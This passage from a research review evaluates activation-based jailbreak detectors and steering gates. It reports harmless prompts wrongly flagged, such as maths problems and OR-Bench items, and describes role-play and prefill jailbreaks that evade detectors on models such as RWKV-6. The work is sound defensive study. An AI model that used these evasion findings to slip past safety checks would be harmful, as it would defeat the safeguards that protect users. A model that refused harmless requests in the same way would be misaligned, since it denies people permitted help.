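In the made-up example, training the detector on labelled examples of wrapped harmless prompts would make it use only the second number. Harmless prompts then score 0 and harmful ones score 1, with or without the template. This works because harm changes the second number and the template doesn't. If the template added (4, 2) instead, it would move prompts in the same direction as harm, and any weights that cancelled the template's effect would cancel harm's effect too.

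Bosco and Srinivasan give a similar explanation for Zamba2's running-state output, where a template moves the activations as far as harmful content does. They conclude that no linear probe can tell the two apart there, whatever its training data. Two training sets are limited evidence for such a broad claim, and a nonlinear detector might still succeed. A simpler option is for the gate to read the same model's attention output, where retraining worked, and steer at another component.

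The test used prompts that were not in the training data, but the results don't show how the retrained detectors handle an unfamiliar template. People often invent new templates, and a detector that has learned not to treat an instruction to start the answer with "Sure, here it is" as a sign of harm may still flag a harmless request framed as a film script.

### When a template hides the harm

A template can also lower the detector's score. In the two-by-two test, RWKV-6's detector flagged every harmful prompt, plain or wrapped, and no wrapped benign prompt. But it flagged none of the harmful prompts inside the "do anything now" role-play, where their average score was 0.011, compared with 1.000 when asked plainly.

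The two-by-two test therefore has to be repeated for every template, with both harmful and benign prompts each time. A detector that flags nothing inside a template also has no false positives there, so testing only wrapped benign prompts would make this failure look like a success.

Bosco and Srinivasan checked whether the fault lay in one badly fitted detector by testing a second one, which they had trained on Llama's activations and mapped onto RWKV-6's with a rotation. Its reading fell from 0.994 on plain harmful prompts to 0.000 on the role-play versions. The two detectors were trained separately and failed in the same way, which suggests that the role-play changes the activations themselves. But both used activations from the same component of RWKV-6, so a detector might still find the harm elsewhere in the model.

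The direction of the change fits this account, though not perfectly. Bosco and Srinivasan compared the shift caused by a role-play template with the refusal direction. The cosine similarity was −0.49 in RWKV-6 and −0.30 in Falcon-Mamba, so the template moved their activations partly away from refusal. It was +0.65 and +0.74 in the residual streams of Llama and Mistral. But Falcon-Mamba's detector caught essentially all the role-play attacks, so a negative value doesn't by itself mean that a detector will fail. The detector's weights also differ from the refusal direction.

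"Do anything now" is a well-known public template that was not designed to defeat this detector. Attacks designed to evade a particular detector can succeed too, as Derya and Sunar's attack on JBShield did.

### Unfamiliar wording and unfamiliar harms

Even without a template, a detector might respond to alarming words or sentence patterns. Bosco and Srinivasan tested for this with pairs of harmful and harmless prompts matched in structure and length. They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only surface features reached 0.54, while a probe on Falcon-Mamba's activations reached 0.99. The activations evidently contain information about harm that those surface features don't capture.

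A detector trained on some harms may still fail to recognise others. In another test, they trained the detector on seven of XSTest's categories of unsafe prompt and tested it on the eighth. AUROC averaged 0.95 across the eight held-out categories, but was only 0.78 for the discrimination category.

The gap was wider when there were few labelled prompts. With four labelled examples, a direction estimated in Falcon-Mamba separated familiar kinds of prompt perfectly but scored 0.75 on a category missing from those examples. With 64 examples, it scored 0.87 on the missing category and caught 57.9% of that category's harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. If four examples are enough for a perfect score on familiar kinds of prompt, that score is weak evidence that a detector will work on other kinds.

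Transfer was better for one new set of harmful prompts. With a detector and steering direction built from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, the gate cut attack success on HarmBench, another such collection, from 93.5% to 5.5%. The detector must have flagged nearly all the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

The detector transferred less well to new harmless prompts. Its near-zero flag rate on XSTest's safe prompts mostly shows that training worked, because it had trained on prompts of that kind. Its 21% flag rate on OR-Bench's hard subset is closer to what an operator could expect from harmless but alarming-sounding prompts outside the training data. That estimate is imprecise because the subset had only about 80 prompts, which gives a Wilson interval of 13.7% to 31.4%.

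Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found weaknesses on both harmful and harmless prompts. (This is a different Kwon from the lead author of *ALTSTEER*.) The probe, a logistic regression on the activation at the last token of the prompt, learned to separate AdvBench requests from everyday Alpaca instructions. On Qwen2.5-1.5B it did so almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.996. Its average scores on four kinds of prompt were:

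| Prompts | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| AdvBench, harmful | 0.97 |
| XSTest, unsafe | 0.49 |
| XSTest, safe | 0.21 |
| Alpaca, harmless | 0.06 |

These are averages, not shares of prompts flagged, but with an average of 0.49 and a threshold of 0.5, the probe probably missed many of the unsafe XSTest prompts. It flagged 12% of the safe ones. The AUROC between the safe and unsafe prompts was 0.79, so the probe detects more than alarming words, which both groups contain. It is still far less accurate than the AdvBench result suggests.

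### Three signals on the same new data

Some signals may transfer better than others. In the *ALTSTEER* comparison described earlier, Kwon and colleagues tested CAST, Latent Guard and alignment with the refusal direction on Llama-3.1. CAST's search had chosen layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25, while the other two signals came from a set of malicious instructions and everyday Alpaca prompts. On new prompts, CAST flagged many harmless maths problems from GSM8K and MATH500, and Latent Guard missed many harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench. Alignment with the refusal direction separated the two groups best.

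CAST's failure is consistent with its result in Sheng and colleagues' test, where it solved no maths problems. Maths problems are plainly not attacks, so a detector that flags them is responding to something other than harm, perhaps to how much a prompt differs from everyday instructions.

The good result for refusal alignment is limited evidence. Kwon and colleagues plot the distributions but don't report flag rates, and the maths problems they use as harmless prompts are easy to recognise as harmless because they contain nothing alarming. The comparison also had no harmless prompts wrapped in a jailbreak template, so it doesn't show whether a template would raise or lower the refusal-alignment score.

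In the finished method, Kwon and colleagues define the refusal direction as the average of harmful prompts that the model refuses minus the average of harmful prompts that it answers. This adds to the earlier concern that the signal may miss successful jailbreaks. A successful jailbreak is a harmful prompt that the model answers, so the more it resembles the others in that group, the lower its score.

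### What a low false-positive rate leaves out

A detector that never flags anything has a false-positive rate of zero, and a recent comparison of guardrails comes close to such a case. In *HE-Guardrail*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three detectors on encrypted prompts, so that the server could block an attack without being able to read it. The decisions on encrypted prompts matched those of the ordinary detectors 99.7% of the time.

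Llama Guard is a separate language model, used here to check the prompt. JBShield, described earlier, checks the activations for a toxic signal and a jailbreak signal. GradSafe pairs the prompt with a compliant reply and calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. These changes tend to be similar across unsafe prompts, so GradSafe flags a prompt if its changes resemble those of known unsafe prompts.

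Min and colleagues tested the three on 1,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts and 2,215 attacks from six families, with Llama-3-8B as the protected model. Without a guardrail, 297 of the attacks would have succeeded. The attack counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Guardrail | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged | Attacks flagged | Successful attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 22 of 1,000 | 1,108 of 2,215 | 70 of 297 |
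| JBShield | 0 of 1,000 | 190 of 2,215 | 0 of 297 |
| GradSafe | 2 of 1,000 | 607 of 2,215 | 3 of 297 |

JBShield failed to flag 77.0% of attacks, averaged over the six families. Average attack success was 11.0% both with and without it, compared with 7.1% with Llama Guard. Judged only on harmless prompts, however, JBShield looks like the best detector and Llama Guard the worst. Min and colleagues attribute the low false-positive rates of JBShield and GradSafe to permissive detection rules.

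GradSafe flagged more than a quarter of the attacks, but the last column shows that nearly all of those would have failed anyway because the model didn't give a harmful answer. If flags within each family had been unrelated to the outcome, GradSafe would have stopped about 72 successful attacks instead of 3, and Llama Guard about 136 instead of 70. Obvious attacks are easy for both the detector and the model to recognise, so even a high D can contribute little if the model already refuses the flagged prompts. The most important flag rate for a gate is therefore its rate on attacks that would succeed without it.

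These results don't settle how well JBShield can work. Min and colleagues used the last layer and one pair of thresholds for every attack, whereas the original method fits its jailbreak direction and layer to a particular attack family. The undefended model also resisted most of the attacks, so only 2 attacks from one family and 11 from another succeeded.

### Harder negatives

Defenders of gates can reply that these failures come from the training data and that more varied examples would fix them. The best evidence for this is the retraining with wrapped prompts, which removed all the false positives on wrapped benign prompts at four of the five places where they occurred, without losing any detections in those tests.

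Kwon, by contrast, found that training the probe on harmful prompts from several sources made it more sensitive to unfamiliar wording but also raised the share of safe XSTest prompts it flagged from 12% to 64%.

The difference may come from which examples each of them added. Bosco and Srinivasan put both harmful and harmless prompts into the templates, so the template no longer predicted the label. Kwon describes adding harmful sources. If the harmless examples were still everyday instructions, alarming wording would have predicted harm even better than before, and the larger training set would have made the detector rely on it more. More data helps when each new kind of harmful prompt comes with harmless prompts that look like it, as in the pairs in XSTest and JailbreakBench.

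### Calibration on separate data

A second reply is that a detector may rank prompts well but have its threshold in the wrong place. Bosco and Srinivasan used a threshold of 0.5 for every model. An operator could instead choose a false-positive rate and set the threshold to match it, using prompts that were not used in training and that include wrapped and alarming-sounding ones. The operator could then measure both flag rates on a third set of prompts.

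A much lower threshold might even catch some of the role-play attacks missed on RWKV-6. Their average score of 0.011 is far below 0.5, but it corresponds to log-odds of about −4.5, while plain harmless prompts on Falcon-Mamba have log-odds of around −23.7. If RWKV-6's harmless prompts also score that low, the lower threshold could catch some of these attacks without flagging ordinary requests. But it would help only if harmless requests inside the same role-play scored lower than the harmful ones.

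Calibration can't correct the ranking of prompts. The detector's AUROC of 0.79 means that a safe XSTest prompt outscores an unsafe one in about a fifth of pairs. Lowering Kwon's threshold would catch more unsafe prompts but push false positives above 12%, while raising it would reduce false positives but miss more unsafe prompts.

### Better signals

The third reply is to measure something the attack can't easily change. Kwon studied prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's response instead of asking for them in the prompt. The model processes the prompt before those words, so the activation at the prompt's last token is identical with and without the attack. The probe flagged all the attacked AdvBench requests and none of the Alpaca instructions, just as it would have without the attack.

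Kwon points out that this protection comes from where the probe takes its reading, and that any classifier that checks only the prompt has it too. It does nothing against attacks that rewrite the prompt, including all the templates above, and it doesn't make the probe better at handling unfamiliar wording.

For templates, a signal has to respond to the request and not to the text around it. The most direct test would copy the one that Bosco and Srinivasan ran on categories of harm. It would train the detector on all templates but one, measure all four flag rates on the template left out, and repeat this for each template. A detector that had only memorised which templates to discount would fail on the one left out.
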